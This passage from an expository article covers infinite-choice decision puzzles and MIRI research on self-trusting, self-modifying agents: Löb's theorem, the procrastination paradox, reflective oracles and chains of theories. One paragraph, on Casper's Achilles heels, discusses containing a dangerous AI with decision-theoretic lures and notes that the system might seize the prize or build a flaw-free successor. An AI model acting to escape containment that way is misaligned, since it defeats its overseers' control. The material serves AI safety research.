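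Later work questions the focus on momentary choices more broadly. *Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) discusses the assumption, common to standard theories, that the moment of decision is special. Tenenbaum's *Precis of rational powers in action*, which summarizes a 2020 book, argues that a theory of rationality should start from long-term ends that no momentary action can achieve. *Rational Powers in Action III*, on The Brains Blog, gives the example of baking a cake, which is a "gappy" action because not everything the baker does along the way is a means to the cake. The example fits eventuality goals well, because a baker who takes a break is still baking, but one whose break never ends does not bake a cake, even if no minute of the break was a mistake. However, the example doesn't determine which break should be the last.

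### Accepting a good enough plan

If there is no best year to open the wine, perhaps any good enough year will do, an approach called satisficing. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that someone choosing how many years of life to ask for should pick a very large number if utility has an upper limit. If it has none, they think we can only rank the options, with two years better than one, and so on. Meacham's version of satisficing permits any act whose utility is within a tiny margin of the upper limit, or above some huge threshold if there is no limit. With a margin of 0.001, the drinker may open the wine in year 999 or any later year.

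An obvious objection is that taking less makes no sense when taking more has no downside. *We Are Optimizers*, a critique of the arguments for satisficing, begins with the sale of a house, where an optimiser wants the best possible price and a satisficer stops looking once an offer is good enough. A seller may have a good reason to stop early, such as the time or money that further searching would take, but then stopping is the best choice overall. Tucker (2017) likewise distinguishes true satisficers from people who want as much of a good as they can get but have a competing reason to take less. The wine drinker has no competing reason, since waiting another year has no downside.

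The objection is strong when a best option exists, but much weaker when none does. A later year would have been better whichever year the drinker chooses, so this is no reason to reject any particular year. Arntzenius and colleagues explain what would make someone settle on a year by comparing the drinker to Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally good bales of hay. A real donkey would go to one of the bales rather than starve.

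A more serious problem is that the margin sets the earliest acceptable year but not the latest. In year 999 the drinker can wait, since year 1000 is also good enough, and can reason the same way every year after that. The rule therefore has to be "open the bottle in the first year that is good enough".

Pollock's later work has a similar gap. *Against Optimality* argues that agents should choose plans instead of single actions, but that best plans usually don't exist, because one can nearly always improve a plan by adding steps towards another goal. For example, a robot that has planned a delivery could also plan to recharge its battery afterwards. In *Publications* (2013), Pollock summarises his advice as finding good plans and improving them as better ones come along. This is sensible for a robot that must work to find improvements, but a better plan comes along every year for the wine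 drinker, who would never drink by following the advice literally.

Satisficing can also save Eve if she applies it to each piece. If she refuses any piece worth less than 0.001, she takes the first nine, which are worth about 0.998 in total, and refuses the rest. This works even if her choices have no influence on each other, because the whole apple is finite and so only finitely many pieces can be above any positive threshold. However, she must turn down small gains that would do her no harm at the time, which standard decision theory forbids.

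### How risk restores a best time to stop

The remaining response is to deny that anyone could face such choices. Decision theorists could exclude problems with infinitely many options, or require utility to have an upper limit. Arntzenius and colleagues regard these bans as ad hoc and would use them only as a last resort. An upper limit would not help here, since neither the wine nor Eve's apple is ever worth more than 1. A more convincing objection is that a real bottle can break while its owner waits, so waiting is not always better.

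Suppose the wine has a 10% chance of being destroyed each year, so it survives n years with probability 0.9ⁿ. A plan to open it in year n then has an expected value of 0.9ⁿ × n/(n+1).

| Year of opening | Value if the wine survives | Chance of survival | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.810 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.547 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.656 | 0.525 |
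| 10 | 0.909 | 0.349 | 0.317 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Year 3 is best, and the drinker has no reason to change this plan later. If the bottle is intact in year 2, opening it gives 0.667, while waiting a year gives 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 on average. In year 3, opening gives 0.75, while waiting a year gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on average. The puzzle disappears because the risk makes the expected value continuous, so that the expected value of a very late opening approaches 0, which is also the value of never opening.

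The best year depends heavily on the yearly risk, r. Waiting from year n to year n + 1 is worthwhile exactly when (n + 1)² is less than 1/r. The drinker should open the bottle in year 31 if the risk is one in a thousand, and around year 1,000 if it is one in a million.

Risk helps Eve differently. If each offer has a 10% chance of being Satan's last, then with probability 1 he will make only finitely many offers, so she can safely take every piece. But risk doesn't help if the reward grows quickly enough. If the wine doubled in value every year, its expected value after n years would be 1.8ⁿ times its starting value, even with a 10% annual risk, and waiting would always look better.

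### Receding horizons and idealised agents

Limiting how far ahead an artificial agent plans may not avoid these problems. Marcus Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* shows that a reward-maximising agent whose planning horizon keeps receding can postpone reward forever. In the wine example without risk, suppose an agent always chooses the best plan for the next ten years. In year 1 it plans to open the bottle in year 11, in year 2 it plans to open it in year 12, and so on, so it never opens it. An agent with a fixed deadline of year 11 would open it then. With the 10% risk, the ten-year planner opens the bottle in year 3, because that is the best year even when it considers later ones.

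Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, argues that even a superintelligent system could have weaknesses of this type, which he calls Achilles heels. These flaws rarely matter in ordinary use but lead to predictably bad decisions in special situations, which an adversary could set up.

In one of his examples, a player starts with $2 and may quit or toss a coin at each turn. Heads multiplies the winnings by a fixed factor greater than 2. Tails on turn k wipes them out and costs the player a further k dollars. If the factor is 3, another toss always raises the expected total. A player who plans to quit after ten heads can expect about $113. But a player who never quits is certain to toss tails eventually, and loses $2 on average. In another example, an agent has a store of utility that doubles at every step, but the agent takes a fixed loss at each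 step to maintain it. If it always waits for the store to grow, it takes these losses forever and never collects anything.

Casper thinks some common reinforcement learning methods, in which a system learns from rewards, could produce agents with this flaw. These methods estimate values with a discounted equation much like the optimality equation. If expected rewards grow faster than the discount shrinks them, their discounted total has no finite value and the agent may pursue it forever. This cannot happen when rewards are bounded and the discount factor is a constant below 1, because the discounted total is then continuous.

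Casper also considers whether people could use such flaws to contain a dangerous system, for example by luring it into giving up resources in pursuit of an ever-growing prize. He objects that this would work only if the system obeyed the rules of the game instead of seizing the prize, and that the system might build a successor without the flaw. He adds that it would be simpler to offer the system a real reward for giving up the resources.

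## 2013 to 2015: the procrastination paradox for agents that trust their successors

Eve and the wine drinker can fail even when they correctly foresee their later choices, but an agent can also defer forever because it trusts a false proof about what its successor will do. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, found this second problem while working on programs that rewrite themselves.

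In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action achieves its goal. The action may be to build a successor, or to rewrite itself into one, which follows the same rule. The agent can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because the successor may be more intelligent and choose actions the agent would never have thought of. Similarly, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not have predicted its moves without being world-class players themselves, but they knew from its code that its moves would be aimed at winning.

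The agent therefore needs a general argument that whatever its successor does will be good, because the successor will act only when it has proved that the action is good. This argument assumes that whatever the successor proves is true, and an agent that uses the same proof system as its successor cannot justify that assumption.

### Provability, soundness and Löb's theorem

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard theory of the whole numbers. ZFC, the standard theory of sets, is strong enough for nearly all of mathematics. A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, and sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound theory is consistent, but some consistent theories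 prove false statements.

A proof is a finite string of symbols, so a number can encode it, and T can express "T proves A" as a statement about numbers. For any statement A, call "if T proves A, then A" the trust statement for A. Anyone who thinks T is sound accepts all its trust statements. Yudkowsky (2020), in *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem*, points out that our confidence in PA comes from experience, since everything it has proved so far has turned out to be true. We might hope to do better by having PA prove its own trust statements.

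Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out. It states that no consistent theory with a computable list of axioms and enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The trust statement for 0 = 1 is "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Because 0 = 1 is false, the statement amounts to saying that T is consistent, so a consistent T cannot prove it.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, extends this to every statement. If T proves the trust statement for A, then T already proves A. The proof is short:

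1. Suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A". Let U be T with the extra axiom "A is false".
2. In U, A is false, so the trust statement implies that T does not prove A.
3. If U were inconsistent, then T could prove A by contradiction. So U can go from "T does not prove A" to "U is consistent".
4. U therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. By the reasoning in step 3, T proves A.

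A theory that proved all its own trust statements would therefore prove everything, including 0 = 1.

### Agents that cannot trust a copy of themselves

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) illustrates this with a machine that may act only once it has established some statement A. The machine builds an assistant to search for proofs in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows that its theory proves A, but without the trust statement it cannot conclude that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. If the proof is astronomically long, the machine may never be able to act.

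Approving a successor is even harder, because the successor has not yet found the proofs it will act on, so the agent cannot check them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. It prevents an agent from approving even an obviously safe rewrite, such as one that leaves its code unchanged.

One way around the obstacle is for each successor to use a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus all the trust statements for T₀, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. But Fallenstein and Soares point out that this agent can rewrite itself only seven times.

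Fallenstein and Soares find the same obstacle in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that doing so is better than not doing so. The machine also cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on unchanged, because it cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent. If the theory is inconsistent, the unchanged machine could later "prove" anything and might happen to choose the best possible policy.

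### The paradox line by line

The Löbian obstacle comes from too little trust, whereas the procrastination paradox comes from too much. The background section introduced the button agent that Fallenstein and Soares describe, which does not care when the press comes. Its reasoning has five lines:

1. Suppose I do not press the button now.
2. At the next step, my successor will either press it or have found an argument that a press will come even if it waits.
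3. If my successor presses the button, there is a press.
4. If it has found such an argument, the argument is correct, so there is a press later.
5. Either way there will be a press, so I can wait.

The agent can establish line 2 by reading its own program, and line 3 is obvious. Line 4 relies on self-trust, because the agent accepts the conclusion of an argument it has not seen. That argument is the same five lines, which depend on the next successor's argument, and so on without end.

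In the formal version, each agent has two parts. A suggester, which is clever but not fully trusted, proposes an action together with a proof that the action has at least as much expected utility as a default action. A verifier checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the default. For the button, the default is to press, which is worth 1, and waiting is worth whatever the next agent's action is worth. To make the agent wait, the suggester needs a proof in the agent's theory T that waiting is worth at least 1:

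1. By the design of the program, the next agent either presses or takes an action that T proves to be worth at least as much as pressing.
2. By the trust statements for T, an action that T proves to be worth at least as much as pressing really is worth that much.
3. So the next agent's action is worth at least 1, and therefore so is waiting.

The verifier accepts this proof, and the agent waits. A theory can extend ZFC and include all its own trust statements, but by Gödel's theorem any such theory is inconsistent. The formal agent could therefore have "proved" anything, including that its default is the worst of all possible policies. Fallenstein and Soares present the five-line version to show that the paradox isn't merely a symptom of this inconsistency, since the reasoning in that version depends only on the agent's trust in its successor and not on how the agent works.

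If T is ZFC, step 2 of the proof is unavailable. The suggester fails, so the verifier falls back on the default and presses the button. If ZFC is sound, no other proof can make this agent wait either. To wait, the agent would have to prove that the button will be pressed later. But its successors run the same program, so they would find the same proof and also wait, and ZFC would have proved something false. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". The agent acts correctly only because it cannot trust its successor, which also stops it from approving harmless rewrites.

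If the first agent uses T₇, the button also gets pressed eventually. That agent can wait, and so can its successor with T₆, but the successor with T₀ has no weaker theory to rely on and must press the button. The level of the theory is a ranking function, which guarantees that the button gets pressed but also limits the number of successors.

### Chains of theories with no last member

The chain might instead go on forever, with theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each extending PA and proving every trust statement for the next. Löb's theorem does not immediately rule this out, because no theory in the chain has to trust itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed such a chain out of consistent theories, but Fallenstein (2013) notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these theories are unsound.

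Yudkowsky's 2013 note on the procrastination paradox shows that this is unavoidable, because the theories in such a chain cannot all be sound. The button example illustrates the proof. Suppose agent n uses Tₙ and presses the button at step n unless Tₙ proves that there will be a press at some later step.

1. Tₙ can prove that agent n + 1 either presses or waits, and that it waits only if Tₙ₊₁ proves that there will be a press after step n + 1.
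2. Tₙ proves the trust statements for Tₙ₊₁. So Tₙ can prove that if agent n + 1 waits, there will be a press after step n + 1.
3. In both cases there is a press after step n, so Tₙ proves that there will be one.
4. This is true for every n, so every agent waits and there is never a press. Every theory in the chain has proved a falsehood.

The theories can still be consistent. If the chain is computable, the proof that makes each agent wait can be verified in T₀, so T₀ proves "there is no press at step 1", "there is no press at step 2" and so on, one statement at a time. It also proves "there will be a press at some step". These statements cannot all be true, but no proof can derive a contradiction from them, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of them. Consistency is therefore too weak a standard for an agent with an eventuality goal.

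The proof assumes, although the note did not say so, that some formula of arithmetic defines the whole sequence of theories. It needs this assumption because "There will be a press at some later step" has to refer to all the later theories in a single formula. A commenter pointed this out, and Fallenstein agreed. The proof does not cover a sequence that no formula defines, but an AI could not use such a sequence, because the AI has to be able to work out which theory its successor will use.

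The commenter also argued that a computable chain would be pointless, because a single theory could replace it. Fallenstein accepted that T₀ proves everything that the later theories prove. If T₁ proves A, T₀ can check the proof and then apply the trust statement. But the chain is still useful, because an agent with T₀ can approve a successor with T₁ but not one with T₀. Fallenstein's own chain consists of sound theories and avoids the paradox by limiting trust to certain kinds of goal, such as never destroying the world.

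### Probabilities in place of proofs

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried in 2013 to escape these limits with probabilities. They started from a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1936, which implies that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own language. If it could, it could express "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it is not true. Christiano and his colleagues replaced truth with a probability P(A) for each statement A, and allowed statements to mention P.

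The reflection principle requires that if P(A) lies strictly between a and b, then the statement "P(A) lies strictly between a and b" has probability 1. An agent with these probabilities knows each of them to any finite precision, but not always exactly.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* shows why this small gap matters, using the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If you assign it 29%, it is true, and if you assign it 30%, it is false. An agent that knew its probability exactly would have to change it in either case. Under the new logic, the agent assigns 30%. It is certain that its probability is between 29.99% and 30.001%, but thinks there is a 30% chance that it is below 30%. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such probabilities exist for all statements at once, though it does not show how to compute them. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection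 paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

Fallenstein and Soares, citing a 2014 report by Fallenstein, write that despite the loophole, this system is subject to the paradox in almost the same form as systems based on proof. To see why, suppose that all the agents share the same P and that agent n presses only if the probability of a press after step n is below 1. Let pₙ be the probability of a press at step n or later.

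1. If pₙ₊₁ is below 1, then by the reflection principle it is certain that pₙ₊₁ is below 1. It is therefore certain that agent n presses, so pₙ = 1.
2. If pₙ₊₁ is 1, then pₙ is also 1, because a press at step n + 1 or later is also a press at step n or later.
3. So pₙ = 1 for every n. Every agent gives probability 1 to a later press, and every agent waits.

The agents would notice the mistake if they were certain that these probabilities were exactly 1, because they could then deduce that nobody presses. But to keep the logic consistent, the reflection principle only makes them certain that the probabilities are above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on. They can therefore still falsely believe that some later agent's probability is a tiny amount below 1, which would make that agent press.

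The principle is difficult to strengthen. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* considers probabilities that both satisfy a reflection principle and describe it. It proves that they cannot give positive probability to the claim that a version of that principle holds and that they are coherent, i.e. that they obey the ordinary laws of probability.

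### Reflective oracles

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor found a version of the paradox whose whole calculation fits into two equations. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Given a program M and a probability p, the oracle's answer O(M, p) is 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

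This freedom prevents contradictions. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then output the opposite of the answer. The oracle can answer 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and both answers are allowed.

In Taylor's version there is one agent for each step, and each gets a utility of 1 if it or a later agent presses, and 0 otherwise. Let Aᵢ be 1 if agent i presses, and let Bᵢ be 1 if agent i or a later agent presses. Then:

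Aᵢ = 1 − O(Bᵢ₊₁, 1)

Bᵢ = protect(Aᵢ or Bᵢ₊₁)

According to the first equation, agent i must press if the probability of a later press is below 1. If that probability is 1, pressing and waiting are equally good, and the agent may do either.

The second equation defines a press at step i or later as either a press at step i or a press at step i + 1 or later. A program that tried to compute this directly would have to run Bᵢ₊₁, which would run Bᵢ₊₂, and so on forever. The "protect" operation avoids this by querying the oracle about the probability that Bᵢ₊₁ outputs 1, then producing a random bit that is 1 with that probability. It first queries whether the probability is above 1/2 and tosses a coin. On heads, it outputs the oracle's answer. On tails, it queries about 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the previous answer, and tosses again. It needs two queries on average.

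Let bᵢ be the probability that Bᵢ is 1. Suppose some bᵢ is below 1. Since bᵢ₊₁ cannot exceed bᵢ, it is also below 1, so the first equation makes agent i press. That makes bᵢ equal to 1, a contradiction. So every bᵢ is 1, and every agent is free to wait. If they all wait, the second equation reduces to bᵢ = bᵢ₊₁, which holds because both sides are 1. The oracle can therefore report that a press is certain even though no agent ever presses.

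When every agent waits, any constant value satisfies bᵢ = bᵢ₊₁. As with the gamblers' optimality equation, the correct value is the smallest, here 0, but the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't require this value. Reflective oracles therefore allow procrastination but don't force it, since the equations also allow every agent to press. Fallenstein suggested ruling out procrastination by requiring utility to be continuous, so that very late actions hardly matter.

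### Weaver's notion of assertibility

Weaver instead changes what an agent must establish before it acts. He adds a predicate, "assertible", to a theory such as PA. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. One axiom lets the agent infer "A is assertible" from A, but no axiom allows the reverse. Weaver omits the reverse axiom because it would guarantee that every justification is correct, including those that rely on the guarantee itself, which would be circular.

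The resulting system proves that all its theorems, and its own consistency, are assertible. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the system cannot in general infer A from "A is assertible". Weaver also proves that if the original theory is sound, the new system never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible.

He then adds a rule that whenever A would permit an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. The machine with the assistant can now act on the assistant's report, because the report shows that A is provable and therefore assertible.

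Weaver's axioms cover two cases that would be missed by a simpler rule that treats "A is provable" as permission to act. In the first, the machine might prove "A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. Each half implies that A is assertible. In the second, the machine might prove that each of the statements A(1), A(2), A(3) and so on is provable, without being able to prove that all of them are true. Every A(n) is then assertible, and one of the axioms makes "A(n) is true for every n" assertible as well.

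Delegation is harder, because the first agent must approve every judgement its successor might make. One option is to make the successor an assistant that only searches for proofs, while the first agent takes all the actions. If the successor may act, Weaver's solution uses repeated assertibility, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal is achieved". When the successor's action guarantees the goal with k layers of assertibility, the decision to activate the successor guarantees it with k + 1. Each agent therefore needs a weaker standard than its successor.

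If κᵢ is the number of layers for agent i, then κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. No sequence of ordinary whole numbers satisfies all these equations, because it would have to fall by 1 forever without going below 0. Weaver introduces the κᵢ as symbols with no definite values and adds the equations as axioms. Any finite set of these equations has a solution in ordinary whole numbers, and a proof uses only finitely many axioms, so adding them does not make the system inconsistent. He suggests thinking of κ₁ as "some unspecified very large number", and doubts that a more standard solution exists for the problem as posed.

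The agents in this chain all reason in the same theory, and each can approve the next. But the chain doesn't seem to solve the button problem. Unlike the values of a ranking function, the κᵢ can decrease forever. Activating the next agent counts as an action, so the rule allows every agent to activate its successor without pressing the button.

### Whether endless buck-passing matters

A reader of Taylor's version objected that the paradox is just a recursion with no base case. The agents' conclusion that someone will press the button after step 1 depends on their reasoning about step 2 being right, which depends on their reasoning about step 3 being right, and so on, but nothing establishes any of these conclusions independently. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds in a countdown, the chain of successors ends and someone presses the button.

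This explanation is correct, but it does not solve the problem. The agent cannot reject the faulty inference, because its trust in its successor makes the inference valid within its own theory. Taylor acknowledged that it is easy to design agents that press the button. The difficulty is to design ones that can also trust an endless sequence of successors. A countdown allows only a finite sequence, as did the theories from T₇ down to T₀.

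Another researcher found the paradox hard to take seriously because real agents don't face infinitely many steps, and many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems. A known deadline does change the outcome, because the agent at the last step has no successor and has to press the button. But the earlier agents can foresee this and all wait, so no one presses it until the last possible moment. If they are wrong about how long they have, they may never press it.

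The same researcher suggested a reply to this objection. People can see immediately that the way to get the button pressed is to press it, even with infinitely many steps. A formal account of reasoning that misses this leaves out part of good reasoning, which is concerning if we intend to rely on the account for AI. This seems a good reason to study the paradox, though it is not evidence that a real system would procrastinate this way.

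Limited computing power is a weaker reason to dismiss the problem. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed. The obstacle to self-trust therefore does not depend on unlimited proof searches, although this result doesn't address whether the problem requires an endless future.

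A little distrust would also make the agent press. If it thinks there is a small chance that none of its successors will press, waiting is worth less than 1, while pressing now is worth 1. Any real successor might break down, so a sensible agent should never assign probability 1 to a later press. However, distrust only helps if the agent remains unsure about its successors as a group. If it thinks that each of them independently has a 1% chance of pressing, it still assigns probability 1 to a later press.

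According to the LessWrong article *Löb's theorem*, the Löbian obstacle was a major focus at MIRI from about 2011 to 2016, but became much less important after the invention of the Garrabrant inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. However, the agents in Christiano's logic also used probabilities, and they still never pressed the button.

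## 2013 to 2025: which goals an endless chain of successors can be trusted with

The countdown from T₇ to T₀ allows only seven rewrites, and starting higher only postpones the end. An agent whose theory contains every finite level (T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on) can approve a successor at any of them, but it has to pick one. If it picks T₁₀₀₀, only 1,000 more rewrites are possible after that.

In an endless chain, the numbering runs upwards instead, from Tₙ to Tₙ₊₁. The obvious attempt is to define each Tₙ as PA plus all the trust statements for Tₙ₊₁. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* gives Will Sawin's proof that such a definition determines the theorems of every theory in the sequence, even though it looks circular, with no last theory to start from. But the sequence it determines here is useless, because every theory in it is inconsistent. If Tₙ₊₁ proves every statement,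 including 0 = 1, then the trust statements for Tₙ₊₁ make Tₙ prove every statement too. The inconsistent sequence therefore fits the definition, and no other sequence does.

### A chain that needs only consistency

At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Paul Christiano and Fallenstein found an endless chain of sound theories by asking for less trust. Each theory proves only that the next one is consistent:

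Tₙ = PA + "if n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

The condition concerns a single candidate proof, so PA can settle it by decoding n and checking each line. If ZFC is consistent, no number encodes such a proof, so the check succeeds for every n and Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

It may seem odd to include a condition that is always met. But without it, Sawin's result would apply as before and every Tₙ would be inconsistent. The condition makes the following consistency proof possible:

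1. Suppose for the sake of argument that ZFC is inconsistent, and let k be the smallest number that encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC. The condition then fails for k, so the extra axiom of Tₖ adds nothing and Tₖ has the same theorems as PA.
2. It follows that Tₖ₋₁ amounts to PA plus "PA is consistent", Tₖ₋₂ amounts to PA plus the consistency of that theory, and so on up to T₀. This is a finite tower, and ZFC is strong enough to prove that every theory in it is consistent.
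3. Steps 1 and 2 use only reasoning available in ZFC. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
4. Now suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. Some finite proof shows this, and ZFC can check it. By step 3, ZFC then proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem ZFC is inconsistent.
5. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The other theories follow one at a time. If Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ could verify this from a finite proof, which would contradict its theorem that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

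The only axiom of Tₙ beyond PA is that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent if a certain condition holds. Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so this axiom is true and Tₙ is sound.

The theories get weaker along the chain, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove this about itself, but the loss is small. Logicians measure a theory's strength with an ordinal. Ordinals extend the whole numbers past the finite and, like whole numbers, cannot keep decreasing forever. Fallenstein points out that the ordinals of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on never rise, so after finitely many drops they stay the same, and by this measure every later successor is as strong as the agent that approved it.

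### Why consistency is enough for safety goals

Suppose the agent's goal is that the world survives past time t, for every t. If the world is computable and only a limited amount of computation can happen before any given time, a program can check whether the world survives past time 500, or past any other time. The goal is then a Π1 statement, which has the form "for every t, a checkable fact holds". Fallenstein shows that Tₙ proves the trust statement for every Π1 statement. For the survival goal, the argument inside Tₙ is:

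1. Suppose that Tₙ₊₁ proves that the world always survives, but that it actually ends before time 500.
2. A finite calculation shows that the world ends before time 500. PA can carry out this calculation, and Tₙ₊₁ contains PA, so Tₙ₊₁ also proves that the world ends.
3. Then Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. But Tₙ proves that it is consistent, so the supposition is false.

An agent with Tₙ can therefore approve a successor that acts only on proofs in Tₙ₊₁. Strictly, the successor proves the conditional "if I take this action, the world always survives". This conditional is a Π1 statement too, because a program can check whether the successor takes the action.

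PA can prove for any particular n that Tₙ proves the consistency of Tₙ₊₁, but it cannot prove this for every n at once, because it cannot rule out that some large number encodes a contradiction in ZFC. So the first agent cannot be sure that its successors will always be able to approve successors of their own. This seems to threaten the agent's usefulness more than its safety, because an agent that finds no proof takes its default action.

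The argument fails for the button. "A press happens at some time" is a Σ1 statement, which has the form "for some t, a checkable fact holds". If it is false, checking any single time cannot show that, so no finite calculation refutes the successor's claim and step 2 of the argument does not apply. As in Yudkowsky's chain, a consistent theory can prove that a press will happen while ruling one out at each particular step.

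A standard example from logic shows that this is a real danger. Adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a theory that is consistent, by Gödel's theorem, but proves that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. So an agent could be certain that its successor's theory is consistent and still have no reason to believe that theory's proof that a press will happen. A deadline removes the difficulty, since a program can check whether a press happens by step 10.

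### Comparing discounted sums

Most agents have to weigh up better and worse outcomes, which a goal like survival does not capture. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that discount the future. Let u(a, t) be the expected utility, between 0 and 1, that the agent receives at step t if it now takes action a. Let γₜ be the weight on step t, and let the weights add up to a finite total c. The agent may take a instead of its default action d if it can prove that

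γ₁u(a, 1) + γ₂u(a, 2) + … ≥ γ₁u(d, 1) + γ₂u(d, 2) + …

Both sides are infinite sums, but finite calculations can bound them. After T steps, the ceiling for a is the sum so far plus all the remaining weight, as if every later step had a utility of 1. After S steps, the floor for d is the sum so far, as if every later step had a utility of 0. Fallenstein and Soares replace the inequality with this statement:

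For every T and S, the ceiling for a after T steps is at least the floor for d after S steps.

a is at least as good as d exactly when every ceiling for a is at least every floor for d. If a is at least as good as d, every ceiling for a is at least a's value, which is at least d's value, which is at least every floor for d. If a is worse than d, the ceilings for a fall towards a's value and the floors for d rise towards d's value, so some ceiling is below some floor. The corresponding pair T and S is a finite counterexample. If the utilities, the weights and c are computable rational numbers, a program can check any given pair, because the weight remaining after T steps is c minus the sum of the weights so far. The comparison is therefore a Π1 statement.

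For example, suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The default yields a utility of 1 at step 5 and 0 at every other step, so it is worth 1/32. The proposed action yields 0 at every step. Its ceiling after T steps is 1/2ᵀ. After six steps the ceiling is 1/64, which is below the default's floor of 1/32, so six steps are enough to refute the claim that the proposed action is at least as good.

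An agent with Tₙ can therefore accept comparisons that its successor proves in Tₙ₊₁, and the chain never ends. Fallenstein and Soares only sketch the full result. With discounting, waiting is worth less than pressing the button now, so a sound theory cannot prove that waiting is at least as good.

The derivation needs only computable ceilings and floors that converge to the right values, so it should work for any continuous utility that has them. It fails for the any-time utility because the ceiling stays at 1 however long the agent waits. The ceiling therefore never drops below the floor for pressing now, and the rewritten statement is true even though never pressing is much worse than pressing.

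"Action a is strictly better than d" is a Σ1 statement, because it means that some lower bound on a's value is above some upper bound on d's. Consistency therefore doesn't justify trusting a successor's proof that a change is a strict improvement, but it does justify trusting a proof that the change is better by at least 0.001, because that is a Π1 statement.

Demski and colleagues have since sketched results for agents that approve successors by maximising expected utility, without requiring proofs.

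### Earlier chains in mathematical logic

Logicians had built endless chains of this kind by 1985. Haim Gaifman had asked whether a program could list an endless sequence of consistent theories in which each proves the next consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently found that it could. As Łełyk and Walsh (2025) explain in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, the theories can even be sound. But the same theorem shows that if the theories are consistent and extend PA, then PA cannot prove the single statement "for every n, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". This limit also applies to Fallenstein's chain.

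Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, give a short proof of this limit, which works by removing the first theory from the chain. They use a weaker base theory, but the idea is the same for PA:

1. Let D be the statement that there is a computable chain whose first theory is consistent and which PA proves to continue in this way forever.
2. Suppose D is true of a chain T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent. T₀ also contains PA, so it proves that the chain continues forever from T₁. Hence T₀ proves D, using the chain that starts at T₁.
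3. T₀ is consistent and proves D, so PA plus D is consistent.
4. This reasoning works inside PA plus D, which therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, PA plus D is inconsistent, so D is false.

In 1988 Albert Visser constructed a chain with much more trust, in which each theory proves every trust statement for the next. Łełyk and Walsh present a version with an escape clause like Fallenstein's, in which Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ unless some number up to n encodes a contradiction in ZF, a standard theory of sets. Visser's theories are consistent, but they prove false Σ1 statements. An agent using one could therefore have a valid proof that a press will happen when none ever does.

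The escape clause keeps the theories consistent but does not guarantee that they are sound. A forum post, *Waterfall Truth Predicates*, applies the same device to truth, using an endless series of truth predicates that each cover only sentences about the later ones. The resulting theory proves that every sentence in Yablo's list is false. Each sentence in that list states that all later ones are false, so if they were all false, they would all be true. Fallenstein's chain avoids this problem because its theories assume so little about each other.

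### How much trust an endless chain can carry

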